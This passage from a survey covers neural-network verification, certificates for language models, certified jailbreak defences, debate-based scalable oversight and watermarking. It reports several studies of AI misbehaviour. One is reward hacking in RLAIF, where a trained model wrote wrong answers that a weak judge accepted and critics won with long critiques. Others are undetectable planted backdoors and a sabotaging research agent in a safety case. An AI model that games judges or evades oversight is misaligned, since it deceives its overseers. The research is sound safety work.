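In a deep network, requiring a unit to be on restricts a value inside the network, so the tool can't just narrow the range of *x*. Instead it adds *β* times the unit's input to the upper bound, where *β* is zero or positive. The bound stays valid because the unit's input is never negative in this branch. The added term is negative for exactly the inputs that the branch excludes, and a good choice of *β* stops them from inflating the bound. *β* is a multiplier like the 2.5 in the three-projects example.

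The method is fast mainly because graphics processors can carry out these steps for many branches at once. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, after first tightening the limits *l* and *u* with its own method.

### Which networks the tools can handle

The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 are now easy to verify. Reluplex timed out on some of them after many hours. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 verification problems for these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

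The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's specifications. Some let an attacker change only one pixel, while others let the attacker change all 150,528 input values.

Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent methods designed to make certification easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about them. The tool left almost 3,000 unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. One of the networks labelled 57.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and for 35.5% the tool could prove that changing pixel values by up to 8 on the scale of 255 would not alter the correct label. Mądry and colleagues' network, which came without a proof, labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, so certification against changes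 of this size still means giving up a great deal of accuracy.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder still to verify. Their attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the input influences the others, multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines bound such products loosely. The competition's two image-classifying transformers have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and at most three layers, and they classify about 60% of images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 specifications, each of which allows pixel values to change by only 1 on a scale of 255.

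### Unproved answers and rounding errors

The competition requires a tool that reports a violation to provide a counterexample, but it accepts "the specification holds" without a proof. That answer earns full points if no other tool finds a counterexample.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 transformer specifications hold, 77 more than the winner proved. This may be correct, but the benchmark's proposers had filtered out pictures for which a strong attack succeeded, so other tools had little chance of exposing a false report. ACT drew ten penalties on other benchmarks, where counterexamples were available. Another entrant, SobolBox, relies on testing. It samples inputs, searches near the extreme outputs and reports that a specification holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox got full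 marks on two benchmarks.

The organizers have added benchmarks with known answers to catch such errors. One contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on that benchmark. Another encodes random 3-SAT problems as ReLU networks, as Katz and colleagues did to prove that verification is hard. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually produce a proof that others can check, which would be a full certificate.

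Rounding is a further problem, because many verifiers reason as if arithmetic were exact. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore get slightly different outputs if they do the arithmetic in different orders.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that were valid only within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove the original specification while another found an input that violated only a loosened version, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the permitted range, and the organizers ran the network on fixed software. If the network's output violated the specification only with an allowance of 0.0001, the tool that found the input kept its points, but its answer could not count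 against a tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so the status of very close cases still depends on the software. A proof that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed program.

### Certificates for language models

VGGNet-16 has slightly more parameters than the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, which has 124 million. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, about 2,900 times as many as VGGNet-16 and more than five million times as many as the larger of the competition's two image-classifying transformers.

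The competition comes closest to language in its safeNLP benchmark. A language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses the list to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Each specification covers the smallest box that contains the lists for many rewordings of a sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the specifications and found counterexamples to the other 662. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a counterexample may be a point in the box that matches no sentence.

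Researchers have since tried to certify language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-2, which represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that an attention head, one of the model's units for relating tokens, would still attend most to the same token if each number could change slightly. Earlier researchers had concluded that two heads had the same role, spotting repeated words. At the smallest change they tried, Zhang and colleagues certified one of these heads on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one.

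They also report the first verification of a model of this size from input to output. However, the certified region contains no other wording of the prompt, because by their own calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. For results that span several layers, they estimate an error term from samples and multiply it by a safety factor (2 for GPT-2). They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a guarantee that relies on a sampled estimate is weaker than an ordinary proof. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, although judging by attacks, up to 90.9% might be certifiable. Each case took about 45 minutes.

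Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved an upper limit on the error of a second, more readable network that imitates one layer of GPT-2. Training the imitation with verification in mind reduced this limit by about 90% at one layer. They could not follow a set of possible prompts through the whole model, so they built the region of states for each layer from sampled rewordings. The proof holds only within that region, which may not include every state the prompts could produce.

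State-space models such as Mamba have a different design that makes guarantees for long texts easier to prove. They read text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. In the simplest case, each step replaces a memory value *h* with *ah* + *u*, where *a* is between 0 and 1 and *u* comes from the new token. If *a* is 0.9 and *u* is uncertain by 0.01, the uncertainty in *h* never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the text. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) extended this idea to small models with several layers.

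One of Xie and Alanwar's certificates covers any number of repetitions of a passage, even if an attacker alters each copy differently. Another covers every text that uses a given set of tokens, but in their tests it was informative mainly when the set contained a single token. The method can also fail when memory values mix. In one of their examples, the true memory shrinks by 15% a step while the interval around it grows by about 20%. They state that their certificates apply to exact arithmetic, not to a deployed 32-bit network.

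Researchers have adapted randomized smoothing to defend larger models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce answers it should refuse. SmoothLLM, the first such defence with a certificate, alters random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once *k* or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates fall gradually, and proposed a weaker assumption, that the jailbreak fails with at least some minimum probability after that many changes. That probability has to be estimated by testing known attacks, so a new attack that tolerates more changes could invalidate the guarantee. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), Lin, Niu and colleagues repair each altered prompt before the model reads it, and bound the probability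 that the defence succeeds.

Deleting random tokens allows a certificate that needs no assumption about how the attack works. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy of it keeps 10 at random, and an attacker may replace any three. The chance that a copy contains none of the three is (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98), or about 73%, so the attack can affect at most about 27% of the copies. If the model refuses 80% of the copies of the original prompt, it still refuses at least 52% after the attack, and the majority decision is still to refuse.

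In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a certificate of this type with Llama-3 and also trained the model to handle incomplete prompts. In their experiments, the success rate of one class of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The certificate covers only a limited number of edits, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who rewrites the whole request. It also depends on the assumption that the model refuses the original prompt.

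Another kind of certificate proves only that a model computed an output as stated, so a harmful output can have a valid proof too. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which takes under 25 seconds to produce a proof of about 101 kilobytes for GPT-2.

### What a certificate says about security

Cullen and colleagues argue that researchers oversell robustness certificates, often by claiming that they give the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They warn that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", because a wrong label can have a certificate too, even when an attack has caused it. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign by a distance of 0.3 and the classifier now labels it a speed limit sign. The altered picture can have a certificate of radius 0.2, which shows only that the classifier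 gives the same label to every picture within 0.2 of it. Even a classifier that gives every picture the same label can certify all of them.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) had already defended certificates. (The ℓp distances include the largest change to any pixel and the straight-line distance.) The paper argues that certification ends the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence, and that models in security-critical uses must at least resist small changes.

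Much of this is compatible with the criticism. If the altered stop sign had a certificate of radius 0.5, and the attacker could not have moved the picture further than that, then the original must have had the same label, and the attack would not have changed it. Cullen and colleagues accept this, and add that the label may have been wrong from the start. So certification ends the cycle of attack and defence for attackers who stay within the radius, unlike the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. It does not protect against an attacker who rotates the picture, unless someone has certified rotations as well. It is also only a minimal requirement for security, so it is not enough on its own.

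The two positions do conflict over whether certificates can make a system less safe. Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees the certified radius can avoid searching within it, so they want only trusted users to see it. Knowing the radius helps only attackers who can make changes larger than the radius, but deployers rarely know how large a change an attacker can make. Cullen and colleagues also fear that people who rely on certificates will neglect other protections, but their argument about labels and distances can't settle how people will behave.

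They go too far in suggesting that the only reliable information for a user is the absence of a certificate. With smoothing, a missing certificate usually means the vote was close, which is a useful warning, but it may mean only that the bound was loose when the method uses convex bounds, as it was for many of the digits in Tjeng and colleagues' comparison.

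## Complexity theory and cryptography in alignment, from 2018

A certificate for an image classifier needs a specification that someone can write as a formula. For a legal contract or a review of medical research, the best specification may be that an expert would approve it after checking every line. Companies train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, but this works badly when the answers are too long or too difficult for them to judge. AI safety researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. Theoretical computer scientists had studied a version of it since 1985, when they began to ask what a weak checker can learn from a stronger prover that may lie.

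### Checking a prover that knows more

A colour-blind person can check a friend's claim that two balls have different colours. The checker hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend says whether the balls were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend is always right, but if they are the same, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is below one in a million.

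Computer scientists call such exchanges interactive proofs. The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the checker must work in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns.

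Shamir's method needs an exact mathematical description of the computation. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, because researchers can ask a person a question but can't inspect the procedure that produces the answer. Complexity theorists represent such a source of answers as an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that Shamir's result doesn't carry over to computations that consult an oracle, and that this led researchers to add a second prover who argues against the first.

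### The debate game

Paul Christiano, who had also worked on MIRI's logical problems, trained in this field. Aaronson writes in *OpenAI!* that Christiano was one of his best undergraduates at MIT, where they wrote a paper on quantum money. Christiano then did a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley while working part-time on AI safety, and later helped start OpenAI's safety group. Aaronson gives him most of the credit for bringing ideas from complexity theory into AI safety.

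At OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game:

1. Two systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to maximise its chance of winning.

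Suppose two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a list of everything relevant to the choice, because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case and the exchange follows a single line of argument. After training, a system can answer without a debate.

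Irving and colleagues explained the game's power by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. On its own, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If one system can offer evidence, the judge can also answer those in NP, where a correct solution can be checked quickly once found. An opponent's reply extends the judge's reach by one level of the polynomial hierarchy, as does each further statement. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, a debate with best play on both sides can answer any question in PSPACE.

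A large dispute can be narrowed to one step that can be checked. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where he says she is lying. They repeat this on the chosen half until only one number is left, and checking whether it is prime settles the dispute.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
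|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 60–63 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 62–63 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 63 |

Alice now has to claim that 63 is prime. The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, notes that 63 is 7 × 9, and rules for Bob. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a dispute about the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 1,000 steps. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob could not have won.

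The first experiment used MNIST digits. The judge was a network that could identify a digit from six random nonzero pixels 59.4% of the time. Two programs that saw the whole digit took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right label and the other for a wrong label that it had to name in advance. The honest program won for 88.9% of the digits. This fell to 74.4% when the other program didn't have to name its label in advance.

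Irving and colleagues called the comparison with complexity classes an analogy. The proposal depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said only experiments could show whether this is true in any particular setting. They worried, for example, that people might keep believing a false statement because it fits what they already think.

### Debaters with limited computing power

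In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know the true count in each half, which is practical only when the numbers are small. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer could finish. Their theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't rule out that a dishonest debater would have the advantage when both have limited computing power.

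Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) fixed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They proved that for a task of *T* steps, an honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps, while the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task. For a thousand-page contract, a person would have to judge only a few passages. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because the argument is already written out and anyone can find an error by repeating the steps.

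People often disagree, so another of their theorems treats each human judgement as a random answer with a certain probability. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw. She has to state how likely a person is to agree with her, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

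Small errors could add up over a long task, so this theorem also assumes that if no judgement's probability changes by more than *δ*, the probability of the final verdict changes by at most *Kδ*. The number of human answers then grows with *K*², and the protocol saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. That number is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the task, though constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary.

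The researchers also wrote a version of this proof in Lean, a proof checker, which verified it. They did this mainly to learn Lean. Lean can't check the assumptions that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately and that someone can write out the whole argument in steps a patient person could follow. The theorems also assume that the human answers are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when people are wrong about some of the questions.

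### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The main attraction of the 2018 game is that the debaters develop only the part of the argument they disagree about, and they lose this if they write everything out. But if they leave the rest unwritten, a dishonest debater can exploit the obfuscated arguments problem, which Elizabeth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments.

Suppose Alice claims that a number *N* is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 to √*N* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run Rabin's test and be practically certain that *N* is not prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor *N*, which cryptographers assume nobody can do efficiently. He has to guess, and will usually pick a range where Alice is right, so she wins even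 though she doesn't know where the factor is either.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob now only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a person can judge it. In the example, Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice can't find the factor, so the range she picks probably doesn't contain it, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, his error is at most about 0.01. Alice's reward depends on the size of the errors she can point out, so she gains very little.

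Their theorem guarantees that if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, her average reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) whatever Bob does. Here *d* is the number of rounds of subdivision and *ρ* measures stability. It also shows that if she is not honest, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can limit her average reward to that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Training that maximises her reward should therefore teach her to answer correctly.

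A stable argument is not too sensitive to errors in any of its parts. If each subclaim has probability at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most *ρε* of being wrong. Suppose a conclusion holds if most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are. If the conclusion required all of 300 studies to be right, *ρ* would be 300.

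Bob can defeat an unstable argument even when it is true, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error. The protocol still excludes a lot of good reasoning, since one wrong step in a long mathematical proof can ruin the result.

Bob also needs a lot of computation. His work grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round, and for ten subclaims this factor is about a billion. With *ρ* = 4 and five rounds, the difference in reward between an honest and a dishonest Alice is only 1/4,096. The theorem describes how the computation grows but doesn't yet give a practical procedure.

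The first version of the theorem, which defined stability by conditional probabilities, was wrong. Three other theorists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error, corrected the definition and joined as co-authors. The correction fits De Millo and colleagues' account, in which mathematicians come to trust a proof as other people rework it.

### Single provers and the cryptographers

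Debate requires two systems of equal ability, one of which must be truthful. Chen and colleagues, at MIT, doubt that this is realistic and return to a single prover. Other theorists had proved that no single-prover method works for every computation that consults an oracle, because the result may depend on all the oracle's answers, and the checker would then have to verify each one. Chen and colleagues' method works if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the answers were wrong. If that fraction is 1%, about a hundred spot checks are enough, provided the prover's computing power is limited. They argue that any conclusion based on human judgement should be this robust, since people make mistakes.

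One of them, Yael Tauman Kalai, had worked with Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum on interactive proofs for checking work delegated to an untrusted computer. Goldwasser had helped invent interactive proofs in 1985. In 2024 Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which Chen and colleagues describe as models that answer a question and then prove to a checker that the answer is correct. The checker almost always rejects a false answer, however the model produced it, but the model has to succeed only on most of the inputs it typically receives. This gives a guarantee for each answer, whereas an accuracy score gives only an average. The method applies to computations that already have interactive proofs, so it leaves out questions of human judgement.

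Goldwasser and other cryptographers have also proved limits on what checkers can do. Under standard hardness assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour) that no efficient test of the model's answers can find. Under similar assumptions, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

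### Experiments with human and model judges

Irving and colleagues had suggested that experimenters could imitate a stronger debater by giving it information the judge lacked. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did this with competitive debaters from New York University. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read, though the debaters could show them short quotations. The judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% of the time with consultancy, in which they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

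A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which used them as debaters on similar stories. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. Language-model judges answered 48%, 54% and 76% correctly, respectively.

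Khan and colleagues also tested the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model predicted the judge would like best. This helped the debater with the right answer more than the liar, so the judges became more accurate. With a single consultant, the same method made the judges less accurate. The result supports the claim for questions about stories, where the judges could rely on quotations that software had checked against the text, but a liar has more freedom where there is no text to quote.

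Most oversight problems involve a difference in ability as well as information. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore compared methods on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic problems in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The comparison with the judge alone is more informative, because a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites measurements in which debate did best of four oversight games, but every game worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

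The theorems assume that the judge can settle the last small question correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges cope with false beliefs, in experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar technologies such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%. Accuracy also rose on related questions that the debaters had not discussed, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this rise was not statistically significant. When groups decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

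Debate helped less consistently when language models were the judges. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Other formats may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better than with debate, and stronger judges did slightly worse.

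None of these experiments used debaters trained on the game, whereas the theory describes what happens after training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, played by the same model, largely prevented this, and accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

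In early runs, however, the critic had learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless the designers restrict them. So the hope that training leads both sides to honesty held only after the researchers had adjusted the rules, and they could see what to adjust because they knew the correct answers.

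None of these experiments used the protocols in the theorems, with their written-out steps or probability estimates. The theorems would also be only part of a case for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Trusting the agent would require showing that it has become good at debate, that being good at debate means being mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The debate theorems bear mainly on the second claim.

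### Aaronson at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had spent most of his career on quantum computing. When readers of his blog asked in 2022 what it would take for him to work on AI alignment, he replied that he would need a technical question he might be able to answer. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and recruited him. Aaronson writes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the one year he had planned became two. He found safety researchers even keener on complexity theory than he was.

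When he announced the move, Aaronson listed three questions he might study. How much can a system learn in an environment where one wrong query could be fatal? What counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, and how hard is it to compute one? How far can a weak system verify a stronger one, with or without debate? He noted that checking an answer is usually easier than producing it, but the gap in machine learning is much smaller than the exponential gap theorists expect for NP.

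He told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2023 that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need something outside themselves that can show when they are wrong. He thought alignment had long had neither. Language models now supplied data, and he looked for small parts of the problem where a theory was possible.

His best-known result from OpenAI is a watermark for identifying text written by a language model. A language model gives each possible next token a probability *p* and normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. In Aaronson's method, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the program picks the candidate with the largest *r*^(1/*p*). Suppose "cat" has probability 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, while "dog" has probability 0.2 and *r* = 0.9. Then "cat" scores 0.5^1.25, or 0.42,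 and "dog" scores 0.9^5, or 0.59, so the program writes "dog". With *r* = 0.8, "dog" would score only 0.33 and the program would write "cat".

Over many such choices, "cat" still comes up 80% of the time, because we can treat each *r* as a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

1. A candidate's score *r*^(1/*p*) is below some value *t* exactly when *r* is below *t*^*p*, which happens with probability *t*^*p*.
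2. The probability that all the other candidates score below *t* is the product of these terms. Their probabilities add up to 1 − *p*, so the product is *t*^(1−*p*).
3. The chance that the candidate's own score falls in a tiny interval at *t* is *p* × *t*^(*p*−1) times the length of the interval.
4. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives *p* times the length of the interval, because the powers of *t* cancel.
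5. Adding this up for all *t* from 0 to 1 gives *p*.

The watermark therefore leaves each token's probability unchanged, but the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *r*, which anyone with the key can recompute. In text that a person wrote, these values average about 0.5, whereas a chosen token with probability *p* has an *r* of 1/(1 + *p*) on average. If a model repeatedly chose between two equally likely tokens, the average would be about 0.67. Over 200 tokens, chance typically moves the average by only about 0.02, so the difference would be easy to detect. When the model is certain of the next token, *p* is 1 and *r* averages 0.5, as in human text, so that token doesn't help detect the watermark.

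The proof relies on the hardness assumption that nobody without the key can distinguish the values of *r* from random numbers. It covers only one choice at a time. If the same few tokens occur again, they produce the same values of *r*, so the choices are no longer independent. It does not cover removal either, and a user can often erase the watermark by having another program reword or translate the text. OpenAI never deployed the watermark.

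Aaronson has since set up a grant-funded group in Austin to apply theoretical computer science to alignment. In the abstract for a lecture, *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science*, Aaronson (2024) described progress in AI safety as "almost entirely empirical". When a reader of *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* asked why theory should matter in that case, he named interpretability, backdoors, watermarks and debate among the areas where it could help, but expected it to play a smaller role than experiment. He also gave an argument that Ilya Sutskever and others had made to him when he joined OpenAI: seeing a method work is enough for most purposes but not for safety, so what people can prove matters even when it lags far behind what is probably true.

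## Interpretability with proofs, from 2020

When Aaronson joined OpenAI, his list of questions included what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output. Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and they usually support their explanations with experiments. Since 2020, complexity theorists, verification researchers and a few alignment theorists have tried to define explanations precisely enough to prove things about them.

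### How researchers test a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe performs a particular task. To test one, they run the network on some inputs, replace the output of every part outside the circuit, and measure how much the network's answer changes. They call this patching. The replacement may be zero, the part's average output, or its output on some other input. If the answer hardly changes, they conclude that the circuit performs the task.

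This evidence covers only the inputs and replacements that researchers tried. A part may also never output zero in normal use, so when its output is set to zero, the network may react to the unusual value rather than to the loss of the part. Researchers can also find different circuits for the same behaviour depending on how they do the analysis, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) considers perhaps the greatest problem.

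Removing parts one at a time can mislead too. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of three units that together compute

ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) + *x*, with *x* between 0 and 1.

The output is always *x*. It becomes 0 if the first unit is removed, 2*x* if the second is removed, and 0 if the third is removed. A researcher who removes one unit at a time will therefore conclude that all three are necessary. But the first two cancel each other, so the output is still *x* when both are removed.

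### The smallest set of features that fixes an answer

Complexity theorists began with explanations of single decisions. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income and also has savings or a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, income and savings are enough to guarantee approval, with or without the guarantor. Income and a guarantor are also enough. No single feature is enough, because approval requires an income and at least one of the other two. The decision therefore has two smallest explanations, each with two features. For an applicant with savings and a guarantor but no income, the missing income alone guarantees rejection.

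Such a set of features is called a sufficient reason. Unlike the imitation models that Rudin criticized, it can't be wrong about the applicant. But it has to hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that no real applicant has, so it may include more features than a person would think necessary.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how hard it is to answer such questions for different types of model. With 50 yes-or-no features and five of them fixed, there are about 35 trillion ways to fill in the rest. A decision tree can be checked without trying them all, by following every branch that agrees with the five fixed features and seeing whether all of them end in the same answer. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, so one can set each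 free feature to its least favourable value and check once. For a neural network, this is the verification problem that Katz and colleagues proved to be at least as hard as 3-SAT.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still easy for a linear model. One adds features to the reason, starting with those whose change would do most to reverse the answer, and stops when the remaining ones can't reverse it. For decision trees this problem is as hard as 3-SAT. For neural networks it is even harder, because one has to propose a set of features and then show that no values of the other features change the answer. The second step adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy, as an opponent's reply does in debate.

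Linear models therefore count as more interpretable than decision trees on this question. The order reverses when the task is to count how many ways of filling in the free features leave the answer unchanged. This count is easy to compute for a tree, but for a linear model it is as hard as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT puzzle.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) states the general principle that a model is interpretable if explanations of it can be computed efficiently, and uninterpretable otherwise. This definition concerns computation more than human understanding. The time needed to check a sufficient reason for a decision tree grows in proportion to the tree's size, so a tree with a million leaves is in the same class as one with five, though Rudin would call only the small one interpretable. The hardness results also concern only the worst case.

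Empirical interpretability researchers seem to have made little use of this work, though verification researchers have computed explanations of this kind for small image networks. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to models that combine several simpler ones, and called their contribution "predominantly theoretical".

### Finding circuits with a verifier

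In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham used complexity theory to prove that many versions of the search for a circuit are intractable even for simple networks, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help. They also proposed the more modest goal of finding a working circuit with at least one component whose removal breaks it.

A binary search reaches this goal quickly. Suppose a network has 72 components in a fixed order, and it performs the task with all of them but not with none. The researcher removes the first 36. If the rest still works, the researcher next tries removing the first 54, and if not, only the first 18. After at most seven tests, the search finds a point where removing the next component in the list breaks the circuit. Many of the remaining components may still be unnecessary.

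Hadad and colleagues wanted smaller circuits and stronger evidence for them. They joined the full network and a candidate circuit into one larger network that gave both the same input. They used the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance, for any small change to a few chosen pictures. They removed components one at a time and kept each removal only if the proof succeeded. For comparison, they ran the same search with a test on the unaltered pictures instead of a proof.

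| Network's task | Components | Average circuit, tested on samples | Share of these that hold for all small changes | Average circuit, with proof | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

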